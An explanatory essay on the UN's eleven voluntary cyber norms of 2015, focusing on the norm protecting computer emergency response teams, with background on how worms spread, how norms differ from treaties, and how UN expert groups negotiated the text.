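# The UN's voluntary cyber norms, the protection of emergency response teams, and why worm outbreaks produced no treaty

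## Worms, response teams and the difference between a norm and a treaty

In June 2015, government experts from twenty countries, meeting at the United Nations, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A voluntary norm is a standard that states say they should follow but that creates no legal duty. Paragraph 13 of the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the norms as items (a) to (k). Under the last one, a state should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks and outbreaks, or use its own teams for attacks. By 2015, self-spreading programs known as worms had been disrupting networks for more than a quarter of a century, but states had no treaty limiting what they could do with such programs, and they still had none as of December 2026.

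### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone having to run it each time, whereas an ordinary virus sits inside a file and spreads when a person opens that file.

Computers on a network run services that accept connections from outside, such as those for sharing files or delivering web pages. Sometimes a service has a flaw that lets a specially built message take control of the machine. A worm running on one computer generates network addresses and sends such a message to each of them. If a machine with the flaw answers, the worm copies itself there and starts the copy, which repeats the process. Software makers fix these flaws with updates, but many owners install updates late or never, so a worm can spread through a flaw that the maker fixed weeks earlier.

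Worm outbreaks move fast because every infected machine searches for more machines to infect. The older and still common form of internet address allows $2^{32}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion. Suppose $V$ of these belong to machines with the flaw, and every infected machine tries $s$ random addresses per second. Early on, each infected machine finds $r = sV/2^{32}$ new victims per second. The number infected, $I$, grows as $dI/dt = rI(1 - I/V)$, where $1 - I/V$ is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. With 100,000 vulnerable machines and 100 attempts per second, $r$ is about 0.0023. The number infected at first doubles about every five minutes, and one infected machine becomes 50,000 in about 82 minutes. Real outbreaks differ from the formula because firewalls hide many machines and the worm's own traffic can congest the network, but the early doubling is typical of worms that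 pick addresses at random.

This procedure does not check which country a computer is in. A random address may belong to a bank in São Paulo or a school in Oslo, and the network delivers the message to either in a fraction of a second. An author can limit the damage, for example by making the worm check for one model of industrial controller before it does any harm, but the worm can still copy itself to other machines. Stuxnet, built to wreck centrifuges in Iran, reached computers in many other countries. A state that releases a worm against one rival may therefore hit companies and hospitals at home or in countries with which it has no dispute.

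The same mechanism hides who released the worm. A victim can usually see only the machine that passed the worm on, which is itself a victim and may be in a third country. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, and often declaring it publicly. To do this, investigators have to trace the worm back through many such machines, and they rely heavily on other evidence, such as intelligence or coding habits.

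### What response teams do

A response team handles computer security incidents for a country or an organisation. Many are called CERTs (computer emergency response teams) or CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams). The US Defense Department's research agency funded the first such team, at Carnegie Mellon University, within weeks of a worm outbreak in November 1988.

When a new worm appears, a response team gets a copy and takes it apart to learn which flaw it uses, how it picks addresses to attack and what else it does to a machine. The team then publishes a warning that explains which update to install, what traffic network operators should block in the meantime and how to clean an infected computer. It also traces infected addresses to their owners and alerts them. Many owners are abroad, where the team has no authority, so it passes those addresses to its counterpart in that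 country and expects the same help in return. This cooperation depends on trust between people who may never have met and whose governments may be on bad terms.

A national team serves a whole country, and foreign teams turn to it when they know of no better contact. Some governments run the team themselves and others designate an outside organisation; the 2015 experts suggested that states without a national team do one or the other. A company's team answers to the company and protects its network. At a software maker, it may also prepare the update everyone else is waiting for, so the outcome of an outbreak can depend as much on private staff as on public staff. Deborah Brown, Anriette Esterhuysen and Sheetal Kumar point out in Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour* that the response-team norm mentions only "authorized" teams, although many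 teams are private or non-governmental and need protection too.

A later group of UN experts explained why response teams were singled out in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Harm to a team undermines trust, hinders its work and can have unforeseen consequences across sectors. The experts added that many states count their teams as critical infrastructure. They also urged governments to keep the teams out of politics and separate their work from other government functions. This advice is sensible because a foreign team will hesitate to send a list of vulnerable machines to an office that may also carry out attacks.

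### Three UN forums

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a small UN group of experts appointed by selected states, and it can report only by consensus. Six met on cyber issues between 2004 and 2021, and four produced a report. The 2016–17 round failed, according to the American Society of International Law's briefing *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*.

An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is a negotiating group open to every member state. Two met on cyber issues, in 2019–2021 and 2021–2025, and they also worked by consensus. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), the UN had never offered all states a dedicated platform on the subject before the first group opened.

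The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum for states on cyber security, replaced the working groups in 2026. Its first substantive session ran from 20 to 24 July in New York under Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Its thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. Companies and campaign groups can gain accreditation if no state objects, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says that only member states can negotiate and make decisions.

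None of these bodies can make law by issuing a report. Diplomats could negotiate a treaty text in such a forum, but governments would then have to join the treaty one by one.

### Four kinds of commitment

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, under international law. A state that breaks it commits an internationally wrongful act and must end the breach and repair the damage. An injured party may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own duties under another agreement. They must be proportionate, involve no force and aim to bring the offender back into compliance. If the breach violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

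A rule of customary law forms when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The rule binds all states, including those that never signed anything, except any that objected persistently while it was forming. A state that breaches it has the same duties to stop and make reparation as one that breaches a treaty, and the injured state has the same right to take countermeasures. It is hard to prove that a customary rule on cyber operations exists, because states conduct most of these operations in secret and seldom explain them in legal terms, which leaves little practice to examine. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* therefore attached great weight to the legal views that governments in the last expert group were about to publish, which would count as evidence of what states believe custom requires.

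General Assembly resolutions on security matters are recommendations. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal business, such as the budget, but only the Security Council can impose duties on them for the sake of peace. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring an Assembly resolution, though its reputation may suffer, especially if it supported the text. Resolutions can also serve as evidence of customary international law when nearly all states back them and the wording expresses a legal duty. The Assembly made a non-binding recommendation of this kind in December 2015, when it adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote. The resolution welcomed the experts' report and called on members to be guided by it, as Kastelic (2026) recounts in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*.

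A voluntary norm carries the least legal weight. The Global Partners Digital guide compares norms to the expectation that passengers give up a seat to someone who needs it more, which people enforce by disapproval. A breach gives the victim no claim to compensation and no right to countermeasures. Other governments can still name the offender and retaliate in ways the law already allows, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions that break no agreement. These responses depend on attribution and on governments willing to spend political capital. A norm may become binding over time if states write it into a treaty or come to treat it as obligatory.

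UN vocabulary makes these distinctions easy to miss, because diplomats discuss "rules, norms and principles" as a single agenda item. Kastelic, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the confusion to the expert group of 2014–15, which gave international law its own agenda item but left "rules" in the title of the old one. The group's final report also uses "norms" both for the voluntary norms in paragraph 13 and for the legally binding "international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" in paragraph 27.

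### Paragraph 10 and the law that already applies

In paragraph 10 of the UN General Assembly's 2015 report, the experts wrote that their norms are not meant to restrict or forbid anything that international law otherwise allows. The norms express what the international community expects, set a standard for responsible behaviour and allow others to assess a state's "activities and intentions".

Suppose one state's intelligence service knocks another's national response team offline for an afternoon. Lawyers could dispute whether a short disruption without physical damage violates the victim's sovereignty. If it does, the act is illegal, and the victim could have demanded reparation even if the norm had never been written. If not, the act remains lawful despite the norm. Either way, the norm leaves the legal position unchanged, but the attacker has fallen short of a published standard. Other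 governments can use that as an agreed basis for complaint and draw their own conclusions about the attacker's plans.

States kept to this reading afterwards. In the first working group, they reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter their binding rights and obligations under international law, and described the norms as additional specific guidance. The UN General Assembly's 2021 OEWG report also keeps the point about assessing states' activities, but omits the word "intentions".

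Existing law binds states online regardless of the norms. The 2015 experts confirmed that the UN Charter applies in its entirety and listed the principles that matter most: sovereign equality, peaceful settlement of disputes, no threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in the internal affairs of other states. The legal part of their report usually uses "must" instead of "should". For example, states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts. A government that used a worm to wreck a neighbour's power grid could therefore violate the ban on force even without a cyber treaty.

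But the general principles leave a lot unsettled. The experts cautioned that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Digital Watch's overview of the negotiations, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, reports that governments have no consensus on whether a cyberattack can amount to an armed attack, which would trigger the right of self-defence. Some hold that only the broad principles of existing law apply to cyberspace, not the law as such. A specific rule could settle such questions, at least among the states that accepted it.

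### The interstate ceiling

The interstate ceiling is the strongest specific rule that states in general have accepted on their own conduct in a field. The rule must be specific, which excludes the UN Charter's ban on force because it covers every means of attack rather than a particular one. It must be accepted across the UN's membership and its rival blocs, so a pact between two governments or within one alliance does not qualify. It must govern states' own conduct, which excludes the cybercrime conventions because they oblige governments to prosecute private offenders. Drafts and proposals do not qualify, however many sponsors they have, because states have not accepted them.

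In cyber security, the most that states have agreed to is the eleven norms and the General Assembly's call to be guided by them. Members of the second working group reaffirmed the norms, still as voluntary and non-binding, in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). A twelfth voluntary norm would lengthen the list without making states' commitment any stronger. The same is true of another resolution repeating the first eleven or a checklist for carrying them out.

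Either a treaty or a customary rule could place binding limits on states' cyber operations. The treaty would have to be in force among states in general and forbid or limit particular cyber operations by the parties themselves, for instance by banning attacks on response teams. A customary rule with the same content would require consistent state practice and evidence that states regard the rule as law.

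The last expert group noted that states might develop further binding obligations "if appropriate", and Russia has proposed a concept for a UN convention on international information security, co-sponsored by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. The Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements at the Global Mechanism's July 2026 session, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by the Russian association NAIIS. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States were among the states that opposed a new treaty in the second working group. Kastelic reports that they saw poor compliance with existing norms and rules as the real problem.

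## How UN expert groups arrived at the eleven norms, 1998–2015

### Russia's proposal of 1998

Russia started the UN process that led to the eleven norms by asking about a ban on information weapons. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Sergei Lavrov (1998), its ambassador to the UN, forwarded a warning from the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov. Ivanov feared "information weapons" whose destructive effect might compare with that of weapons of mass destruction. He defined an information war as one country damaging another's information resources and systems while protecting its own. Under the attached draft resolution, governments would have given their views on legal regimes to prohibit the development, production or use of particularly dangerous information weapons. These would presumably have included a worm built by a state to wreck foreign networks.

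Russia soon dropped the question about a ban. It introduced a revised draft on 28 October that, according to a press release from the United Nations (1998), asked for views on legal regimes to secure global information systems and combat "information criminality". The press release's summary of the draft does not mention prohibiting weapons. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote that December and passed a new one on the subject every year afterwards.

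According to Healey and Maurer's *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (2016), the United States largely ignored these resolutions for a decade. It promoted its own series on creating a "culture of cybersecurity" because American officials thought good defences would achieve more than limits on attack.

### How an expert group works

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) starts with a General Assembly resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to study a subject with the help of experts. The Secretary-General appoints them "on the basis of equitable geographical distribution". In practice, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) picks the states, as the retired Canadian ambassador Paul Meyer explains in ICT4Peace's *Another Year, Another GGE* (2015). The governments then choose the experts. For a later group on outer space, UNODA says that the Secretary-General invited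 states, which nominated their own experts.

Formally, the experts advise the Secretary-General, but Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that such groups increasingly work as negotiations between governments. The groups have no formal rules of procedure. By established practice, every member must agree to any substantive recommendation, and in some cases one expert's objection has prevented a report.

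Consensus here means that nobody formally objects, so a member can accept a text while disliking parts of it. An expert who cannot accept a paragraph can block the whole report, so the others have a reason to soften or drop that paragraph. This helps explain much of the cautious wording in GGE reports.

If the experts agree, their chair sends the report to the Secretary-General, who passes it to the General Assembly. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, then considers a resolution on the subject, which may authorize another group. If the experts don't agree, the Secretary-General informs the Assembly that they met but reached no consensus.

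### The first three groups, 2004–2013

The first group, made up of experts from fifteen states, met three times in 2004 and 2005 under a Russian chair, Andrey Krutskikh, but ended in failure. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2005), the Secretary-General attributed the failure to "the complexity of the issues involved".

According to *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet by the UN's disarmament office, the experts discussed how information technology affects national security and military affairs. Digital Watch's *UN Group of Governmental Experts* identifies this subject as the main source of disagreement. The experts also discussed whether the group should deal with the content of information or only with infrastructure. Rules on infrastructure would cover attacks on machines and networks, while rules on content could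 also apply to political speech from abroad. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), an Estonian diplomat who was a member of the last GGE, adds in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* that the permanent members of the Security Council would not agree on a direction and that few other governments were interested.

Interest grew after the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007. A second group of fifteen experts, again under Krutskikh, agreed on a report in July 2010. It was short, with five recommendations, and Tiirmaa-Klaar relays an account that the experts discarded a longer draft at the last minute. They recommended further dialogue on norms and wrote that "additional norms could be developed over time" (UN General Assembly, 2010). India's expert was a senior director of its national response team, but the report does not mention response teams.

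The third group, chaired by Deborah Stokes of Australia, went further in June 2013. Its fifteen members, who included experts from China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do online. Healey and Maurer write that a few countries had disputed this until then, above all China, which preferred new law made for cyberspace. The agreement made it harder for states to claim that no law governed their conduct online, but it left open how particular rules apply. According to Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015), China also blocked any reference to the principles of humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, arguing that endorsing them would legitimise armed conflict in cyberspace.

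Most of the norms in the UN General Assembly's 2013 report restate duties states already had, such as not using proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts. Response teams appear only under confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding between states. The experts encouraged national teams to exchange information but did not ask governments to refrain from interfering with those teams.

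### The group of 2014–15

Carlos Perez of Brazil chaired the fourth group, which had twenty members. Five were the permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The others were Germany, Spain, Estonia and Belarus from Europe; Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Pakistan and Israel from Asia; Egypt, Kenya and Ghana from Africa; and Brazil, Mexico and Colombia from Latin America. The group held four week-long sessions, beginning in July 2014, and reached consensus on 26 June 2015, the last day of the last session.

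Most of the experts came from foreign ministries. Pakistan sent an official from its military's joint headquarters and Mexico a police attaché, but nobody listed in the UN General Assembly's 2015 report held a post in a response team. Russia sent Krutskikh and the United States sent Michele Markoff, both of whom had also been members of the first two groups.

In a speech in Geneva, *An Overview of the Identification of Norms in the GGE*, Markoff (2016) credited Chinese and Russian colleagues with prompting the idea of peacetime norms. They had observed that most state activity in cyberspace takes place in peacetime, so the law of armed conflict does not cover it. Markoff noted that other law does, including the rules on state responsibility and human rights. But the observation led Markoff and others to ask whether additional voluntary norms would make cyberspace more stable if all responsible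 states kept them.

### What Washington proposed and what the group adopted

On 14 May 2015, less than six weeks before the final session, Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, set out four such norms in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2015) includes the testimony. Painter said the United States had already proposed "several" of the norms for the group's draft. It had apparently proposed three and held back the one on commercial theft, according to Just Security's *"International Cyber Stability" and the UN Group of Governmental Experts*. On 18 May, Secretary of State John Kerry presented five similar principles in a speech in Seoul, which the State Department's *Norms of State Behavior in Cyberspace* reprints.

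| Subject | Painter, 14 May | Kerry, 18 May | Adopted text, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | No online activity that intentionally damages it or impairs its services to the public | No online activity that intentionally damages another country's infrastructure or impedes its use | Close to Painter's wording, but limited to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" (f) |
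| Response teams | No activity intended to stop national teams from responding; no use of teams to enable intentional harm online | No attempt to stop teams from responding; no letting one's own teams cause harm | No harm to the information systems of another state's authorised teams; no use of such teams for "malicious international activity" (k) |
| Help for other states | Cooperate with requests to investigate crime, collect evidence and mitigate malicious activity from one's territory | Mitigate malicious activity from one's soil; do what one can for victim states | Respond to appropriate requests when critical infrastructure is under attack (h); consider how best to cooperate against crime and terrorism (d) |
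| Commercial theft | No theft of business secrets to give one's own companies an advantage | No theft of business secrets for commercial gain | Nothing |

The response-team norm almost certainly came from the United States. Markoff and the State Department both list it among norms the country had "long championed". Both accounts are American, but the texts support them. The adopted norm keeps Painter's two parts, one protecting foreign teams and one restricting a state's own, and opens with the same words, "conduct or knowingly support". Kerry's speech cannot have been the source, because the group already had the proposals when he gave it. Healey and Maurer credit the speech with setting events in motion, which may be true of the summits later that year but fits the GGE less well.

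Painter's version would have protected the ability of "national" teams to respond to incidents, but the experts changed the wording, and the adopted norm protects the information systems of "authorized" teams.

The change to the norm on critical infrastructure was larger. The added condition about international law means that an operation the law already permits does not breach item (f), even if it damages a power station. The norm therefore adds little to existing law. The group also left "critical infrastructure" undefined. Grigsby counts sixteen sectors on the American list and nine on the German one, and the American list includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios, according to Just Security.

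Governments agreed to the rule on commercial theft outside the UN expert groups. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft, and Britain reached a similar agreement with China in October. In November, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, affirmed the rule for all countries. Healey and Maurer judged it the most controversial of the American proposals. They quote Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency, who said he knew of only four countries besides the United States that could truthfully deny stealing for commercial advantage.

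Companies had been proposing norms too. Microsoft published six in December 2014, and in the last it proposed that states assist private efforts to detect, contain and recover from attacks. This would have helped defenders but not protected them from the states themselves. A closer model for the response-team norm is humanitarian law, which protects medical and relief workers, including those of the Red Cross, as long as they stay out of the fighting. Response teams likewise receive protection and must not take part in attacks. Meyer compared the adopted norms with the protection that humanitarian law gives to civilian facilities and first responders, and observed that the GGE had extended the idea to peacetime. Meyer made this comparison after the norms were adopted, so it is not evidence that the drafters had the Red Cross in mind.

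Other governments also got things they wanted. According to Markoff, the norm against the spread of malicious tools came from states other than the United States. According to Grigsby, Russia had a passage added to the section on law at the last minute, saying that states should substantiate their accusations against one another. "A few key States", in Markoff's words, resisted stronger statements on international law, and the group's rapporteur, James Lewis, described the result as "workaround language". Afterwards Krutskikh could present the norms as a step towards new international law, while Washington celebrated the adoption of its proposals.

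The agreement still surprised many observers. Edward Snowden's disclosures of American spying had damaged trust, the United States had suspended its cyber dialogue with Russia over Ukraine, and China had suspended its working group with the United States. Healey and Maurer offer several explanations, including personal attention from leaders, a Chinese delegation willing to compromise and months of hard diplomacy. They also suggest that governments saw a modest gain for relatively little sacrifice. This last explanation is persuasive because no state took on a legal duty by agreeing to the text.

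### The eleven norms

In paragraph 13 of their 2015 report, the experts offer the norms as "recommendations for consideration by States". The norms can be sorted by what a government must do to follow them.

| Kind | Item | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | (f) | Not intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| Restraint | (k) | Not harm other states' authorised response teams or misuse their own |
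| Help | (a) | Cooperate on measures for stability and security, and prevent harmful practices |
| Help | (d) | Consider how best to share information, assist each other and prosecute terrorists and criminals |
| Help | (h) | Respond to appropriate requests when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Help | (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share remedies |
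| Protection | (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| Protection | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| Protection | (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| Protection | (i) | Keep supply chains trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions |
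| Judgement | (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |

Some of the sorting is debatable. Item (e) also restrains governments, though mainly in how they treat people online. Item (c) is worded as a restraint, but it requires states to pay attention to what others do from their territory.

Only (f) and (k) are direct statements that states should refrain from a particular kind of operation against one another, and only (k) is not limited to acts that are already illegal. Norm (k), which covers response teams, is therefore the clearest case in the list of states saying they should give up something that might otherwise be legal.

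None of the eleven norms mentions worms. A state that released one could violate (f) or (k), depending on what the worm hit, and (i) covers the spread of malicious tools. But as Meyer remarks, a cynic could read (i) to mean that states should stop such tools from spreading but remain free to develop and use their own.

The experts added that some states, particularly developing countries, might be unable to carry out the measures until they had the capacity. Helping a foreign victim or securing a supply chain takes trained staff and money. A state needs neither to leave another country's response team alone, so lack of capacity is a weak excuse for violating norm (k).

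### Resolution 70/237

Russia introduced the resolution on the report in the First Committee on 30 October 2015, with China and the United States among the sponsors. More than eighty states eventually sponsored it, and the committee adopted it without a vote on 6 November, according to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). The General Assembly plenary adopted it on 23 December, also without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015).

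The General Assembly called on states to be guided by the report. This made a text negotiated by twenty governments a recommendation to all UN members, most of which had no expert in the group.

The resolution did not change states' legal obligations, because the Assembly only recommended the norms and the report describes them as voluntary. For the same reason, its adoption without a vote is weak evidence that states regarded the norms as law. The resolution also covered the report's section on international law, but the duties described there were already binding.

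The diplomatic effect was greater. Ebo and Prizeman explain that UN negotiators often treat wording adopted by consensus as "agreed language", which they can reuse in later texts without negotiating it again. Wording that passed on a divided vote is less likely to be treated this way. After December 2015, diplomats defending the response-team norm could point to a text that no state had opposed, and anyone who wanted to weaken it would have to reopen negotiations.

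In the same resolution, the Assembly asked for a fifth expert group to start in 2016 and continue the work on norms and on how international law applies. That group ended in 2017 without a report.

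## The response-team norm, clause by clause

Paragraph 13(k) of the UN experts' 2015 report has two sentences. Under the first, a state should neither "conduct" nor "knowingly support" any "activity to harm" the computer systems that authorised response teams in other countries use. Under the second, it should not use such teams "to engage in malicious international activity". The report does not define these terms or set up a body to interpret them, so each government decides for itself what the norm covers.

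### Conduct, support and purpose

"Conduct" covers what a state's own agencies do. "Knowingly support" extends the norm to outsiders the state helps, such as a criminal group it pays or equips. *Submission of Australia's independent expert to the United Nations* (Weaver, 2020) points out that states therefore cannot evade the norm by using proxies. A government that knows of a group's attacks but does nothing to stop them probably does not breach the norm, since tolerating an attack is not the same as supporting it. Norm (c), on letting others use a state's territory, fits that case better.

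The phrase "activity to harm" suggests that harm must be the purpose and not just a side effect. In the summary at the front of their report, the experts wrote more broadly that states should not harm these systems. But the summary also omits the condition about international law from norm (f), on critical infrastructure, so it is a loose paraphrase and weak evidence of what they meant.

Norm (f) covers "ICT activity", meaning the use of information and communications technology, whereas norm (k) covers "activity" of any kind. Bombing a response team's server room would therefore fit the wording of (k). Weaver, a member of the 2019–21 expert group, reads all eleven norms more narrowly, as covering only ICT activity that could threaten international peace and stability. That reading would exclude the bombing and many minor intrusions.

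The paragraph does not limit the norm to peacetime, but American officials read it that way, and Markoff's account of the negotiations describes the whole effort as a search for peacetime norms. According to the letter of transmittal in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), however, the General Assembly had also asked the experts to study the use of information technology in conflicts, which suggests a wider scope. In a war, humanitarian law allows attacks on military objectives, and a response team that defends an army's networks could be one. The norm would not apply to an attack on that team under the American reading, but under the literal reading the attack could be lawful and still go against the norm.

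### Harm, and the case of quiet spying

Wiping a team's servers, encrypting its files or flooding its website until nobody can reach it is clearly harm. It is less clear how serious the damage must be. DFAT's *Public Consultation* (2020), a compilation by Australia's foreign ministry, includes a submission from the Institute for International Cyber Stability asking states to specify how much harm they had in mind. The institute noted that international law already forbids the most serious attacks, such as those that amount to a use of force. If states tied the norm to a legal rule, a victim could respond as the law allows. But this would also make the norm less useful, because its main value is in discouraging lesser attacks that may be legal.

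It is less clear whether the norm covers spying. An intelligence service could break into a foreign team's network and copy its files for a year without disrupting it. The service would obtain reports of unpatched software flaws, lists of vulnerable companies and confidential messages from teams in other countries.

One can argue that this is not harm, because the norm protects systems and the systems still work. International law does not generally prohibit espionage, and governments that spy on one another are unlikely to have given up such a valuable target without saying so. But security engineers treat a loss of confidentiality as damage to a system. The 2021 expert group also mentioned confidentiality, alongside integrity and availability, when it discussed product flaws under norm (i), according to the UN General Assembly's text of its report. And a team that leaks will soon receive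 fewer reports, which is the loss of trust that the experts warned about.

The wording better supports excluding spying from the norm. The experts wrote that harm to teams can undermine trust, which doesn't imply that everything that undermines trust is harm. In practice, though, the exemption is narrow. Intruders often alter a system to stay inside it, and a team that finds them may have to shut down and rebuild its network, possibly during an outbreak.

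### What counts as a team's systems

A team's "information systems" include at least its computers and networks, and presumably the data on them. They do not include its staff, so a government could put a foreign team's analysts on a sanctions list without touching the team's machines. It could also cut the telephone and internet links that victims use to reach the team. The original American proposal would have covered that because it protected a team's ability to respond, but the adopted wording probably does not, unless the links belong to the team. It is also unclear whether servers that a team rents from a cloud company count as its own.

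### Which teams are protected

Presumably a team's own state decides whether it is "authorized", since no international body has that job. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has published a checklist of voluntary steps for carrying out the eleven norms. One step is for governments to issue a list of all declared response teams on their territory, sorted into national, sectoral and organisational teams. A public list would make it harder for an attacker to claim it didn't know a team was authorized. But a government could also list a military hacking unit, and nobody else would have the authority to remove it.

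The norm protects private response teams only if their governments have authorised them. If a foreign state disables the servers of a software maker's team that lacks this authorisation during an outbreak, that state can argue that the norm doesn't apply, even if many countries are waiting for the team's update.

This fits poorly with how teams work during an outbreak. In APC's *Joint civil society feedback on the Open-ended Working Group*, organisations including FIRST, the global association of response teams, recommended taking the shortest path between the responders most able to stop the damage and warned against exchanging information only between government bodies. The norm protects the official teams along such a path but may not protect others that matter just as much.

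The words "of another State" exclude a government's own teams, so a government that closes its national team because the team's warnings are embarrassing does not breach the norm. The words also may not cover systems that belong to an international organisation. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* describes CSIRTAmericas, a network of more than 47 teams from 22 countries set up by the Organization of American States. The norm covers the authorised national teams in the network, but an attack on a platform they share might not count as an attack on the team of any one state.

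### Using a team to attack

The norm's second sentence would clearly cover a national team that sends foreign companies a security update containing spyware. It may also cover a state that takes over another country's team and sends the spyware in that team's name, because the wording refers to authorised teams in general, not just the state's own.

The sentence applies only to "malicious international activity". Governments seldom describe their own operations as malicious, and a team that spies only on local journalists is not acting internationally. Some cases have both domestic and international elements. In November 2015, reports suggested that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University had helped the FBI identify users of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. The FBI could call such help domestic law enforcement, but people worldwide use Tor. GPPi's *National CSIRTs and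 Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) mentions the case when discussing fears that teams were becoming politicised. Digital Watch lists intelligence gathering and law enforcement as possible misuses of response teams, although the norm mentions neither.

Some national teams belong to ministries and others to police forces or intelligence agencies, as New America's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* explains. The norm does not forbid a team from being part of an intelligence agency that also attacks foreign networks. Such an agency would arguably breach the norm's second sentence if a foreign company reported a flaw to the team in confidence and the agency's hackers then used it in an attack. But outsiders could rarely prove where the hackers had learned of the flaw.

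Other states should still leave the team alone. Under humanitarian law, a hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection, usually after a warning. The response-team norm has no such exception. If the agency's attackers and defenders share a network, a state that disables the attackers' servers may take the response team offline too. That state could say it was trying to stop an attack, not to harm the team, so whether it broke the norm again depends on how one reads "activity to harm".

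The obvious remedy is to keep the two jobs apart. The 2021 experts suggested that governments adopt a national framework setting out each team's status, authority and mandate. Eneken Tikk, a cyber policy researcher, edited a commentary on the eleven norms, published by UNODA, in which Tikk's *Recommendation 13 (k)* (2018) is the chapter on response teams. A later guide, Kerttunen and Tikk's *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (2021), recommends keeping national teams autonomous from intelligence services, security services and the military, and limiting them to mitigating and managing incidents and helping victims recover. It also recommends that states developing military cyber forces publish their doctrine and rules of engagement. The guide's examples show how much practice varies. The teams of Laos, Burma and Vietnam operate under civilian communications ministries, while Azerbaijan's is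 under a state service for special communication and information security.

### What the 2021 experts added

The expert group of 2019–21 devoted paragraphs 65 to 68 of its report to the norm. Paragraph 65 connects response teams with international peace because they detect incidents and limit the damage. Another passage in the report suggests a further connection, which is that cooperation between national teams can help governments substantiate their findings before they reach a conclusion about an incident. If a response team can show that a blackout came from a criminal's worm, its government is less likely to blame a rival state. This also explains the warning against politicising teams, since other countries have little reason to believe a team that adjusts its findings to suit its government.

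Paragraph 66 covers teams that count as critical infrastructure, so the response-team norm overlaps with norm (f). An attack on such a team could breach both norms if it also violates international law.

In paragraph 67, the experts suggested that states publicly declare that they will not use response teams for malicious international activity, and that they respect the ethical principles that guide the teams' work. Oddly, they did not suggest an explicit promise not to harm other countries' teams, which is the first half of the norm. Kerttunen and Tikk propose a "Not-Our-Behaviour" commitment, in which a state would promise neither to harm nor to exploit response teams. They compare it to a nuclear power's promise not to use its weapons first. Nobody can verify such a promise in advance, but it would make a later breach more embarrassing.

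The ASEAN checklist, which the UN's disarmament office and research institute helped prepare, has a similar weakness. It recommends that teams have no political affiliation and that governments consider laws to protect them. It also suggests a code of conduct reminding team members not to take part in offensive operations, and a public promise by the government not to misuse the team. None of the steps listed under this norm is aimed at the military and intelligence units most likely to attack a foreign team, so a government could complete them all and still break into its neighbour's team. The checklist also mentions the legal expertise that officials need to draft a "national interpretation of the norm", so ASEAN evidently expects each state to decide for itself what the norm means.

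### A worm that spreads too far

A hypothetical outbreak illustrates how the norms would apply. State A's military finds a flaw in file-sharing software that offices around the world use, and keeps it secret. It builds a worm that exploits the flaw and erases disks, then releases it inside an electricity company in State B. The worm picks its targets at random, and by evening it has reached State C, which A has no dispute with. Hospitals there cancel operations, and C's national response team loses the servers it uses to analyse malicious programs. Investigators later prove that A was responsible.

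A's secrecy about the flaw seems to conflict with norm (j), under which states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share remedies. But the experts did not say that states must report every flaw they find. In 2021 they suggested that states consider legal frameworks and policies to guide such decisions. Kerttunen and Tikk cite the American policy, adopted in 2017, as an example of how to carry out (j). Under that policy, officials disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If A held such a review and chose to keep the flaw secret, it could say that it had followed the norm.

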